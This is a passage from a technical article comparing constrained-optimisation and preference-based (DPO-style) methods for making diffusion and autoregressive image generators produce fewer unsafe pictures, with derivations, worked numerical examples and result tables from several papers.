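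Unlike diffusion models, autoregressive image generators build a picture token by token, as a chatbot builds a sentence, so they have exact probabilities. This removes one obstacle to preference training, though others remain. *VCE* (2025), which starts from the ordinary DPO loss to make such generators safer, warns that using that loss directly can make fine-tuning unstable.

Refusal can also happen outside the generator. If a chat assistant receives the request and writes the prompt for the image generator, it can decline before any picture exists. It is unclear how many commercial image products in 2026 work this way, or use autoregressive generators, since companies do not always publish their designs. An assistant can catch requests that are plainly forbidden, but it has no reason to decline "a summer evening at the beach", so the generator or a filter behind it still has to prevent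 nudity in those pictures. Anyone who downloads an open model such as Stable Diffusion can also run it without an assistant.

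## The case for limiting the model's average harm

The case for constraining average harm, rather than adding a fixed penalty for it, is that people can interpret the constraint's threshold without reference to the training code, which they can't do with a penalty's weight. Training also sets the weight automatically through a Lagrange multiplier, so developers don't have to find it by trial and error.

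### What a threshold tells people

A company can write a limit of 1% on unsafe pictures into its policy before training starts. An outside tester can then check the finished model by generating a few thousand pictures and counting the unsafe ones, without seeing the training code. A weight of 5 on the safety penalty only sets how much safety counts relative to the other terms in the training objective. It doesn't tell anyone how many unsafe pictures the model will still draw, because that depends on how many it drew before this training.

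For a service with many users, the average harm per image also tracks the total harm. A generator that makes a million images a day produces 80,000 unsafe ones at a rate of 8% and 10,000 at a rate of 1%. A developer who wants to limit how much harmful material enters circulation can decide what total is acceptable and calculate the limit on the average from it.

A threshold is easy to interpret only if the cost it limits is. A limit on a yes-or-no cost is a rate, such as 1 in 100, but Safe RLHF set its limit of −3 on the output of a trained cost model, where −3 has no everyday meaning. Khalafi and colleagues had a similar problem with picture-quality scores, whose scales differ widely. They rescaled each score by the pretrained model's average and standard deviation, so that a threshold of 0.5 requires the average score to improve by half a standard deviation. They find thresholds more intuitive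 than weights, which is fair, but half a standard deviation of a preference score is still much harder to picture than a rate of 1 in 100.

### The closest model within the limit

The problem that Khalafi and colleagues set, of staying as close as possible to the reference model while average rewards reach their thresholds, has an explicit solution. Written for a distribution $p$ over pictures, the problem is

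$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_i(x)]\ge b_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m$$

where each $r_i$ is a reward and $b_i$ its threshold. A safety limit fits this form with $r=-C$ and $b=-d$, which turns the constraint into $\mathbb{E}_p[C]\le d$.

The solution takes only a few lines. For a single safety cost, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(p,\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})+\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_p[C]-d\big)=\mathbb{E}_p\Big[\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+\lambda C(x)\Big]-\lambda d$$

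Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference model's by an exponential of the cost and rescaling:

$$p_\lambda(x)=\frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{-\lambda C(x)},\qquad Z(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{-\lambda C(x)}\big]$$

Taking the logarithm of $p_\lambda$ and substituting gives

$$\mathcal{L}(p,\lambda)=\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\lambda)-\log Z(\lambda)-\lambda d$$

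Only the first term depends on $p$, and it is zero exactly when $p=p_\lambda$, so $p_\lambda$ is the best model for any weight $\lambda$. With several rewards, the exponent becomes the weighted sum $\sum_i\lambda_i r_i(x)$. The formula behind DPO has the same form, with a single reward divided by $\beta$ in the exponent.

The right weight comes from the terms that remain, known as the dual function:

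$$g(\lambda)=-\log Z(\lambda)-\lambda d,\qquad g'(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{p_\lambda}[C]-d$$

The slope of $g$ is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit $d$. Climbing $g$ therefore raises the weight while the model violates the limit and stops when the average cost equals $d$. If the reference model already complies, the slope at a weight of zero is zero or negative, so the weight stays at zero and the model does not change.

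Under this solution, "preserving everything else" means exactly that pictures with the same harm score keep their relative probabilities, because the exponential multiplies them by the same factor. A model that drew twice as many watercolours as photographs among its safe beach scenes would still do so.

### From 8% unsafe to 1%

Take a model that produces unsafe pictures 8% of the time and a limit of 1%. With a yes-or-no cost, the exponential divides the odds of an unsafe picture by $e^{\lambda}$. The odds have to fall from 8:92 to 1:99, so

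$$e^{\lambda}=\frac{0.08/0.92}{0.01/0.99}\approx 8.61,\qquad \lambda\approx 2.15$$

Every unsafe picture becomes one-eighth as probable as before, and every safe picture becomes about 7.6% more probable (0.99 divided by 0.92). The distance from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}=0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.08}+0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.92}\approx 0.052\ \text{nats}$$

which is a small change. Removing the unsafe pictures altogether would take 0.083 nats and an infinite weight.

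The multiplier also measures how quickly the model moves away from the reference as the limit tightens. Khalafi and colleagues point out that a large multiplier means the constraint is hard to satisfy, and that loosening it slightly would let the model stay much closer to the reference. In the example, loosening the limit from 1% to 1.1% would bring the model about 0.002 nats closer, which is the multiplier times the change in the limit. At a limit of 2%, the multiplier would be only 1.45, and the model would move 0.034 nats from the reference.

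The weight of 2.15 suits this starting point only. Suppose the developer keeps it as a fixed penalty and applies it to other models:

| Unsafe pictures before training | Unsafe pictures after, with a weight of 2.15 | Weight that would give 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24% | 0.70 |
| 8% | 1% | 2.15 |
| 50% | 10.4% | 4.60 |

On the riskiest model, the penalty leaves ten times as many unsafe pictures as the developer wanted. On the mildest, it moves the model further from the reference than the limit requires. A 1% constraint would give the right weight in all three cases.

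### When the multiplier leads to the right model

The derivation swapped the order of two operations. The original problem is to find the closest model among those that comply, while the method finds the best model for each weight and then the best weight. Strong duality holds when both give the same answer. In the example, $g(2.15)$ equals $0.073-0.022$, which is 0.052 when computed from the unrounded values and matches the KL of the constrained solution.

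Strong duality holds here under the mild condition that some model strictly satisfies every constraint, because the KL divergence is convex in $p$ and each average is linear in $p$. If a developer demands both very low harm and near-perfect agreement with forbidden prompts, there may be no such model, and the multipliers would then keep growing.

A developer trains a network, though, and so cannot choose $p$ freely. For networks, Khalafi and colleagues use the path-wise KL and prove strong duality, assuming that the class of networks can produce any distribution over denoising paths. They consider this assumption mild because image models have so many parameters. But the sampler's fixed-width Gaussian steps rule out some path distributions however large the network is, so the result is best read as an approximation.

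The group's earlier paper, *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, is more cautious on this point, noting that the problem is no longer convex in the network's parameters and that strong duality then fails. It bounds the resulting error by the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. One term in the bound grows with the square of the number of image dimensions and shrinks with the square root of the number of denoising steps. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels and 1,000 steps, that ratio is about 19,000 before constants and logarithms. The bound shows which errors matter, but a developer can't use it to work out how far a real model is from the ideal one, so measuring the harm rate on fresh pictures is a better check.

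The training algorithm follows the standard approach of alternating between updating the model and updating the multipliers. Each of the $m$ multipliers starts at $1/m$, and the model takes several gradient steps between multiplier updates.

The sign of the multiplier update needs care. With rewards, the Lagrangian is $\mathrm{KL}-\sum_i\lambda_i(\mathbb{E}[r_i]-b_i)$, and its slope in $\lambda_i$ is $b_i-\mathbb{E}[r_i]$. The update is therefore

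$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_i+\eta\,(b_i-\mathbb{E}[r_i])\big)$$

The copy of the paper on a co-author's website has $\mathbb{E}[r_i]-b_i$ instead, which would increase the weight of rewards that already meet their thresholds. It also omits the threshold term from the dual function. Both look like misprints, since the paper's Lagrangian is correct and its trained models came close to their thresholds.

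In the 8% example with $\eta=20$, the multiplier rises from zero to 1.4, 1.62 and then 1.76 over three rounds if training finds the best model each time. The unsafe share falls from 8% to 2.1%, 1.7% and then 1.5%. Each later round moves the multiplier roughly a fifth of the remaining way to 2.15.

### Balancing what a model draws

*Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* uses constraints to make sure that a model doesn't neglect part of its training data. Its objective keeps the model close to a main dataset $q$, and each constraint keeps it close to a further dataset $q^i$:

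$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{KL}(q^i\,\|\,p)\le b_i$$

The divergence has the model in second place here, so it becomes large when the model rarely draws something that the dataset contains. Each term equals a constant minus the average of $\log p$ over its dataset. The weighted sum of the terms is therefore smallest when the model copies a weighted mixture of the datasets:

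$$p^*=\frac{q+\sum_i\lambda_i q^i}{1+\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

The threshold again has a concrete meaning in theory. If the dataset's images form a separate class and the model draws that class faithfully, $\mathrm{KL}(q^i\|p)\le b$ means that the class must make up at least $e^{-b}$ of the model's pictures, so a limit of 2.3 nats guarantees it at least one picture in ten. The meaning is much less clear in practice, because the algorithm limits the denoising loss instead of the KL. Converting one limit into the other requires the entropy of the class's images, which nobody knows for real photographs. If the classes have equal loss limits, the model draws more from those with higher entropy, whose images vary more.

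The group trained models with and without constraints and compared their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, with lower scores being better.

| Training data | What the constraints protected | FID without constraints | FID with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST handwritten digits | 4s, 5s and 7s, made scarce | 15.9 | 13.4 |
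| Celeb-A celebrity faces | men, 42% of the photographs | 19.6 | 11.6 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | cassette players, French horns and golf balls, made scarce | 36.0 | 27.3 |
| MNIST, fine-tuning on 9s | the digits the model already drew | 45.9 | 25.2 |

In the first three rows, the constrained models also generated the rare classes more often. FID improves when the mix of classes is closer to that of the comparison set, so part of the gain may come from better class balance rather than sharper images.

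The experiment in the last row is closest to safety training. The model had learned every digit except 9 and was then fine-tuned on 9s. It soon overfitted to the new digit without a constraint, but when it was constrained to stay close to the pretrained model, it learned to draw 9s and kept the other digits. Safety fine-tuning carries the same risk of forgetting, though this experiment tested the constraint only on a very simple dataset.

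Mixing datasets, however, is a poor way to remove harmful content. Suppose 8% of the main distribution is unsafe and the developer adds a constraint based on a collection of entirely safe pictures. The mixture's unsafe share is $8\%/(1+\lambda)$, so reducing it to 1% requires a weight of $\lambda = 7$. Seven-eighths of the model's output would then resemble the safe collection, whatever its subjects and styles. The exponential solution reaches the same limit while diverging from the main distribution by 0.052 nats, so the 2025 version is much better suited to limiting harm.

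### Constraints on style in Stable Diffusion

Khalafi and colleagues tested the 2025 method on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained small added weight matrices on prompts naming 45 animals, such as "cat" and "gorilla", and tested on six others, including "octopus". Their code differentiates each reward through the sampling steps, which works when a formula or neural network computes the reward.

One experiment used MPS, a model of human preferences. Training on MPS alone tends to produce oversaturated pictures with harsh, high-contrast textures, so the experiment added scores that reward low saturation and low local contrast. When all three scores had the same fixed weight, training favored the two style scores and the MPS score fell. The constrained model, which was trained to meet a threshold for each score, came close to all three. The saturation threshold of 0.5 standard deviations required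 average saturation to drop from 0.106 to about 0.071, where 0 is grey.

The group also varied how strict the limits on saturation and contrast were. At thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations, the KL from the pretrained model was 0.18, 0.30 and 0.33 nats. The saturation multiplier was 0.08 and 0.01 at the looser settings and 1.20 at the strictest. With PickScore instead of MPS as the preference model, the KL was 0.14, 0.11 and 0.29 nats. Stricter limits generally move the model further from the pretrained one, as the theory predicts, but single training runs are noisy enough to break the pattern.

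In another experiment, four quality scores each had a threshold of 0.5. The model trained with equal weights overfit to one score and neglected harder ones such as HPS, another preference model. The constrained model raised every score to its threshold and stayed closer to the pretrained model. Constrained training took only slightly longer, at 64 minutes on one GPU compared with 60 for equal weights. In the saturation experiment, both methods took 33 minutes.

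A smaller experiment limited the new model's KL divergence from both Stable Diffusion and a version of it fine-tuned for aesthetics, and also applied the saturation threshold. The new model ended about equally far from both, at 0.101 and 0.097 nats, and met the saturation requirement to within 10%. A developer who has already fine-tuned a model could use the same setup to add a safety limit without losing the benefits of that fine-tuning.

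Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 paper constrained nudity, violence or any other harmful content. The 2025 paper names safety as a possible application, but its experiments concern saturation, contrast and picture quality. Harm would be a harder test for two reasons. First, saturation is computed from pixels by a formula, so the model can improve the score only by making less saturated pictures, but it can satisfy a harm classifier by making pictures that the classifier misjudges. Second, saturation can be measured in every picture, while unsafe pictures become rare as training succeeds. In these experiments' batches of 64 pictures, a model exactly at a 1% limit would produce no unsafe pictures 53% of the time. With $\eta=20$, an empty batch would lower the multiplier by 0.2, and a batch with two unsafe pictures from the same model would raise it by 0.43. Even with quality scores, the group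 had to smooth its estimates over several batches in the four-score experiment.

### Could a well-chosen weight do the same?

In the ideal problem, a fixed penalty with the right weight leads to the same model as a constraint, so a reader can accept the whole derivation and still see no need for the constraint.

The sceptic is right about the final model, so any advantage must lie in how the weight is found. With a single constraint, finding it is not very hard. The harm rate falls steadily as the weight rises, so a developer can train with a weight in the middle of a range, check whether the harm rate is too high or too low, and halve the range accordingly. Starting from a range of 0 to 8, six training runs narrow the weight to an interval of 0.125. At half an hour per run, as in the saturation experiment, this takes three hours. The multiplier finds the weight in one run, which is convenient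 but not a decisive advantage.

The advantage grows with the number of limits. A developer might want separate thresholds for nudity, gore, hateful symbols and likenesses of real people. Trying every combination of five weights for each would take 625 runs, and halving ranges no longer works neatly because changing one weight affects the other three rates. The alternating algorithm still needs only one run, but it updates four numbers instead of one.

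A constraint also spares the developer a new search whenever the base model changes, whereas a fixed weight has to be tuned again.

The experiments can't show how much this helps, because Khalafi and colleagues compared their method only with untuned, equal weights. Their results show that arbitrary weights can work very badly. Safe RLHF's test of seven fixed weights was somewhat stronger, but too coarse to be conclusive. The evidence therefore supports the constraint as a reliable way to find a good weight, but offers little reason to think it produces better models than careful tuning.

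### Changing the multiplier while the model samples

Training normally ends with one set of network weights for one limit. If a company later tightens its limit from 1% to 0.5%, it has to train again. Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference*, avoid this by moving the search for the multiplier into the sampling process. They train one network that takes the multiplier as an input, so it can denoise towards the right distribution for a whole range of weights. Sampling then works on a group of samples that share a multiplier. At each denoising step, the sampler

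- moves every sample one step towards the distribution for the current multiplier;
- computes a preview $\hat x_0$ of each finished sample from the network's prediction;
- evaluates the constraints on the previews and averages them over the group;
- raises the multiplier if the average violates the limit and lowers it if there is slack.

The preview uses a prediction that the sampler needs anyway, so the only extra work is evaluating the constraints.

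Early previews are mostly guesswork, but the group proves, under a list of assumptions, that the influence of an early error on the final multiplier shrinks geometrically with every later step. The multiplier ends near its ideal value, and the remaining distance depends mainly on the step size and on errors late in sampling, when previews are good.

Hadou and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of Gaussians, wireless networks and investment portfolios, but not on images. In the wireless problem, 200 users shared a channel and each needed a minimum average data rate. Without constraints, the users' average rate was 2.96 and the feasibility score, which reflects how well the minimum rates were met, was 85.6%. The new method raised feasibility to 95.5% at an average rate of 2.80. A method that corrected every sample separately reached 91.9% feasibility at an average rate of 2.59. A model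 trained on expert solutions had the highest feasibility, 99.3%, but the lowest average rate, 2.48.

Their comparison with dual training is relevant to Khalafi's approach. A network trained while the multiplier was changing, without the multiplier as an input, met the limits less well even when the final multiplier was close to the right value. The group attributes this to the network blending the targets it had seen during training. The network became competitive only after they froze the multiplier and trained further, and this took more than ten times as many outer training rounds in total as the new method. An image developer using the alternating algorithm should therefore keep training the generator after the multiplier has settled. The new method also performed better when the group changed the required data rate after training, which is similar to the situation of the company with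 a new limit.

The method is hard to apply to pictures for several reasons. The researchers computed the network's training targets from an explicit formula for the desired distribution. For an image generator, that formula contains $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, the probability of a finished picture, which diffusion models don't provide. Averages also suit a wireless network better, because a user who gets a slow connection in one moment can make up for it in the next, whereas a harmless picture doesn't undo a harmful one. Finally, the method needs a group of samples to average over, and a user may ask for only one picture. A developer could find the multiplier on a large test batch and then keep it fixed for customers, but in the wireless tests, freezing the multiplier at its final or average value increased the total violation.

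### Unstable multipliers and a remedy

Every version of this approach relies on a multiplier that settles down. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, studied what happens when it doesn't. They used a diffusion model as a control policy, which starts from random noise and denoises it into an action for a robot. The policy draws an action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to

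$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\lambda\,(Q_c(s,a)-h)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Q$ and $Q_c$ are the predicted future reward and cost, $h$ is the limit and $\beta$ sets how much the policy varies its actions. This is the same kind of exponential as in $p_\lambda$, so any swing in $\lambda$ changes the whole distribution that the denoising steps aim for.

In tests on simulated robots, the ordinary multiplier swung up and down and the policy repeatedly broke its limit. The group traces this to a feedback loop. Early in training, the cost predictions are poor, so the multiplier moves in the wrong direction and distorts the policy. The policy then collects misleading experience, which is used to make the next predictions.

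Their remedy, an algorithm called ALGD, replaces the usual penalty with an augmented Lagrangian, an idea from the optimisation literature of the 1960s. It adds a quadratic term to the penalty:

$$\frac{\big(\max\{0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(Q_c-h)\}\big)^2-\lambda^2}{2\rho}=\lambda\,(Q_c-h)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(Q_c-h)^2$$

The equality holds as long as the expression after the maximum sign is positive, and $\rho$ sets the strength of the squared term. The effective weight on the cost becomes $\lambda+\rho\,(Q_c-h)$, so it rises as soon as a violation occurs, before the multiplier $\lambda$ has increased.

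With this change, the policy reached its limit faster and the multiplier stopped oscillating. ALGD met the cost limit on every task in two standard collections of simulated robots and earned competitive rewards. The square wasn't sufficient by itself, since adding it to a conventional method whose policy is a single Gaussian did not improve the results consistently. ALGD also averages several cost predictors, so part of its stability may come from better cost estimates.

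The same correction would be easy to add to an image generator, with one adjustment. Cheng and colleagues apply the square to each action separately and state that this leaves the best policy unchanged. Their formula supports the claim only in special cases, because with a positive multiplier the added term is zero only for an action whose cost lies exactly at the limit. A picture with a cost of 0 or 1 never lies exactly at 0.01. It is safer to apply the square to the batch average $\hat J_C$, which gives an effective weight of

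$$\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\rho\,(\hat J_C-d)\big\}$$

The extra part vanishes once the average reaches the limit, which leaves the original solution unchanged. In the 8% example with $\rho=20$, it adds 1.4 to the weight at the start of training and nothing once the rate has fallen to 1%. A large $\rho$ would also amplify the noise of small batches, so the developer would still need smoothing or more pictures per update.

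The augmented version also weakens the sceptic's argument about weights. The convex theory doesn't hold for real networks, so the curve of the best trade-offs that training can reach between harm and closeness to the reference may have a dent. No fixed weight leads to a model inside the dent, and with an ordinary multiplier, training swings between the models on either side. A strong enough quadratic term can make training settle on a model inside the dent.

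It is unknown how often image generators need this remedy. A robot's cost predictor has to learn while the policy changes, but the developer of an image generator can train the cost model beforehand and keep it fixed, which removes the main cause of the loop. Constrained Policy Optimization would also avoid a lagging multiplier, but none of these four papers applies it to an image generator, and Cheng and colleagues cite it only as background.

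## The case for teaching safety through preferences and rewards

Preference training needs only pairs of pictures and a judgment of which one in each pair is better, while a constraint needs a threshold and a cost model whose numbers have a fixed meaning. For example, people labeling the pairs only have to agree that a picture of a street fight is better without the blood. They don't have to place the bloody version and a nude portrait on one scale of harm.

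Pairs also show the model what to draw in place of a harmful picture. A model can meet a 1% limit on nudity with blank canvases, landscapes or dressed figures, whereas a pair that ranks a dressed portrait above a nude one teaches it to favour the dressed portrait. Pairs also keep supplying bad examples as the model becomes safer, because each safety pair contains an unsafe picture, whereas a multiplier runs short of them near a 1% limit.

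Training is also simpler. With DPO, the developer trains one network on a fixed set of preference pairs, without using a reward model, stabilizing a multiplier or generating new images. Other researchers use reinforcement learning with an explicit reward, but they do not set a limit on harm either.

### A preference loss made of denoising errors

DPO compares the probabilities a chatbot assigns to two finished answers. A diffusion model can't provide these probabilities for pictures, so Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues developed to improve picture quality in general, compares denoising paths instead. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) and a survey, *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), outline the derivation.

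It starts by applying DPO's formula to a whole path. Both models begin from the same random noise, so that term cancels and a sum over steps remains:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T}\mid y)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)}$$

Strictly, training on preferences requires the denoising paths by which the current model could have reached each picture, but a preference dataset contains only the finished pictures. Diffusion-DPO approximates these paths by adding noise to the finished pictures with the ordinary forward process. D3PO, a closely related method, uses noisy images from the model's own sampling.

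Once the finished picture $x_0$ and its noisy version $x_t$ are both known, the forward process determines a Gaussian distribution for $x_{t-1}$. Its mean follows the same formula as $\mu_\theta$, with the true noise $\epsilon$ in place of the predicted noise. Averaging a term of the sum over this Gaussian therefore leaves only a difference between two squared errors:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,y)}\Big]=-\omega_t\,D(x),\qquad D(x)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y,t)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,y,t)\|^2$$

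The weight $\omega_t=\beta_t^2/\big(2\sigma_t^2(1-\beta_t)(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$ depends only on the noise schedule. $D(x)$ measures how much worse the new model is than the reference model at removing noise from the picture, and is negative if the new model is better.

The sum over all $T$ steps equals $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality allows moving that average outside the logarithm at the price of turning the loss into an upper bound. For a preferred picture $x^+$ and a rejected picture $x^-$, the result is

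$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta T\omega_t\,\big[D(x^+)-D(x^-)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The safety methods below replace $\beta T\omega_t$ with a single constant. Each update picks one random step, adds noise to both pictures and runs both networks on each. That makes four network evaluations, while DDPO must run 50 denoising steps to produce a picture to score.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two $D$ values, so it doesn't require the model to get better at drawing the preferred picture. This example uses a constant of 1,000 and invented errors. Before training, both $D$ values are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If the new model's error falls by 0.001 on the preferred picture and rises by 0.002 on the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.05. The loss would fall just as far if the errors rose on both pictures, by 0.010 on the preferred one and 0.013 on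 the rejected one. A developer therefore has to check picture quality separately.

A low loss also doesn't prove that the preferred picture has become more probable, because adding noise with the forward process amounts to replacing each picture's log-probability in DPO with its ELBO, which is only a lower bound. Preference training that uses bounds usually has this weakness.

### Safety pairs without annotators

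Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, applied this loss to safety without paying anyone to compare pictures. They first released the method as SafetyDPO, which is different from SafeDPO, the method for chatbots. They started with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking and illegal. A language model wrote short captions around each concept, then rewrote every caption to remove the harm. The image generator drew both versions. The resulting dataset, CoProV2, contains 23,690 pairs. The group used 15,690 for training and the rest for testing.

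The group labels the pictures by their captions alone, assuming that the picture drawn from the harmful caption is the worse one. Two automatic classifiers flagged only about half of the pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.5 drew from the harmful test captions, so many pictures labeled "unsafe" may have been harmless. The group also instructs the language model to rewrite each harmful caption as "a very positive statement", even one opposed to the original. The safe picture can therefore differ from its partner in mood as well as harm, and training doesn't separate the two differences.

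Each pair enters the loss twice. Writing $x^S$ and $x^U$ for the safe and unsafe pictures and $y^S$ and $y^U$ for their captions, the total is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S\succ x^U\mid y^U)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S\succ x^U\mid y^S)$$

The first term trains the model to draw the safe picture when given a harmful caption. On its own, this rewards ignoring the caption, so the second term rewards drawing the safe picture for the caption that describes it. Without the second term, classifiers flagged 16% of pictures from harmful test captions instead of 7%, and pictures matched ordinary captions less well.

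Liu and colleagues also tested two kinds of refusal image as the preferred picture. With a black image, the classifiers flagged 21% of outputs and FID rose to 85.4, compared with 71.0 for the paired safe pictures. With a warning sign placed over the unsafe picture, they flagged 16%, and picture quality held up. These results fit the earlier calculation that a blank canvas lies much further from the reference model than an altered version of the picture does. A model can be trained to produce refusal images, but closely matched safe pictures are easier for it to learn.

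### Seven experts in one set of weights

A single model had trouble learning all seven categories together. The network has to use the whole scene, not just the object, to distinguish a harmless kitchen with knives from a threat with a knife. The group therefore trained a separate safety expert for each category, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to $W$. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, a rank-4 addition has 8,000 numbers to train instead of a million. Each expert took about two hours to train on one GPU for Stable Diffusion v1.5.

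Seven experts loaded at once would interfere with one another, so the group merges them into one LoRA with a method called Co-Merge. It runs 100 unsafe captions through every expert and records which expert reacts most strongly at each neuron. The merged LoRA takes each neuron from the expert that had the strongest reaction there for the most captions.

The merged version left between 4% and 9% of pictures flagged in each category, while one LoRA trained on all the data left 16–22%. It also beat every expert in that expert's own category. Liu and colleagues credit specialisation, but Co-Merge may simply alter the model more strongly, because it favours the strongest reaction at every neuron. Plain averaging of the experts left 14% flagged and affected ordinary pictures slightly less. Raising the rank from 4 to 8, which also allows a stronger change, cut the flagged share to 3% and raised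 FID from 71.0 to 73.4.

The group compared AlignGuard with three other methods. ESD-u and UCE are forms of concept erasure, which edits or fine-tunes a generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. SLD leaves the weights unchanged and steers each picture away from unsafe content during generation. The group used the CoProV2 test captions and two sets of prompts written by people, I2P (4,703 prompts) and Unsafe Diffusion (932). They computed FID and CLIPScore, a measure of how well a picture matches its caption, using 3,000 harmless captions.

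| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Flagged on CoProV2 | Flagged on I2P | Flagged on Unsafe Diffusion | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51% | 36% | 52% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| SLD | 27% | 19% | 30% | 71.5 | 32.2 |
| ESD-u | 22% | 25% | 21% | 73.0 | 29.6 |
| UCE | 33% | 30% | 38% | 72.0 | 32.0 |
| AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 16% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

The comparison gives AlignGuard an advantage, because it trained on all 723 concepts while the other methods received only the seven category names. When the group gave the erasure methods the full list, the share of UCE's CoProV2 images that were flagged fell to 2%, but its FID rose to 245 and its pictures no longer matched their captions. ESD-u degraded less, with an FID of 117. This result supports the case for preferences better than the main table does, because training on paired pictures let one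 model unlearn hundreds of concepts, while erasing them by name severely degraded the model's images.

AlignGuard also worked on two other generators. On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, it cut the flagged share on I2P from 31% to 8%, but FID worsened from 68.9 to 75.2. On 200 concepts outside the training list, it left 6% flagged on both SDXL and v1.5. Results vary between runs, though. Training on a tenth of the data left 10% flagged, but training on half left 17%.

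For open models, Liu and colleagues recommend adding the merged LoRA to the original weights and releasing only the combined weights. Someone who downloads the model can switch off a filter in minutes, but they can't subtract the LoRA because it was never released separately.

### Putting the safety cost into the labels

Training purely on safety pairs gives a model no reason to make attractive pictures. In a later comparison, AlignGuard's pictures for ordinary prompts scored −0.106 on ImageReward, against 0.161 for the original model. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, tried to teach safety and general quality together. Their method, SC-DPO, gives each picture $x$ for a prompt $y$ a combined score:

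$$R_\lambda(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,C(x)$$

$R$ comes from PickScore, a model of human preferences, and $C$ from a cost model that the group trained on pictures labelled by GPT-4o. In each pair, the picture with the higher combined score becomes the preferred one, whatever its label was before. Training then uses the Diffusion-DPO loss on the new labels. (The loss as printed lacks the minus sign in front of its constant, so the constant has to be negative for training to favour the preferred picture.)

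The choice of $\lambda$ can determine which of two pictures training favours. Suppose an unsafe picture has $R=22$ and $C=3$, and a safe but less attractive one has $R=21$ and $C=-1$. Their combined scores are $22-3\lambda$ and $21+\lambda$, so the safe picture scores higher only when $\lambda$ is above 0.25. At 0.15, the value that Ruan's group chose for its main experiments, the unsafe picture would score 21.55 and the safe one 21.15, and training would push the model towards the unsafe picture.

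In general, a label flips once $\lambda$ exceeds the gap in reward divided by the gap in cost. After that, the size of the cost no longer matters, because the loss uses only the order of the two pictures. A slightly suggestive picture and an extremely violent one count equally as rejected pictures. Once $\lambda$ is high enough to flip every such pair, raising it further changes nothing. Ruan and colleagues note that the method then becomes the same as AlignGuard's.

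Despite the word "constraint" in its name, SC-DPO enforces no threshold. The developer fixes $\lambda$ before training, it affects only the labels, and nothing adjusts it if the finished model still draws too many unsafe pictures. In the group's own test, $\lambda$ controlled the outcome only loosely. Values of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 left 26.0%, 22.1% and 21.5% of I2P pictures flagged. A developer with a limit of 10% could conclude only that raising $\lambda$ further probably won't be enough.

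The training set, SCP-10K, has 7,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 3,000 pairs of harmless pictures for clean prompts. To build the harmful pairs, GPT-4 searched a large collection of real users' prompts for sensitive content, and SDXL drew the unsafe picture. GPT-4 then wrote a milder prompt, which SDXL used to edit the unsafe picture, so the two pictures share most of their layout and the harmful part is the most consistent difference between them. The clean pairs come from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human choices, so that training also covers ordinary preferences. During training, the group also adds altered copies of pairs whose loss falls unusually slowly, for instance with sharper edges or shifted colours.

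The group ran its tests on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using sexual prompts from the I2P and NSFW-56K collections. RECE, the closest competing method, erases concepts by editing the model's weights directly.

| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | Flagged, sexual prompts in I2P | Flagged, NSFW-56K | ImageReward on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.90% | 57.05% | 0.161 |
| RECE | 4.70% | 13.70% | 0.071 |
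| AlignGuard | 10.53% | 19.80% | −0.106 |
| SC-DPO | 4.40% | 13.65% | 0.282 |

SC-DPO's lead over RECE on safety is too small to mean much. The gain in picture quality is a better argument for the method. CLIPScore on harmless captions stayed at the original 26.6, compared with 25.7 for AlignGuard, and FID was 19.4, compared with AlignGuard's 22.3. One would expect these results if safety pairs alone reduce general quality and the 3,000 clean pairs protect it, but the group didn't train a version without the clean pairs.

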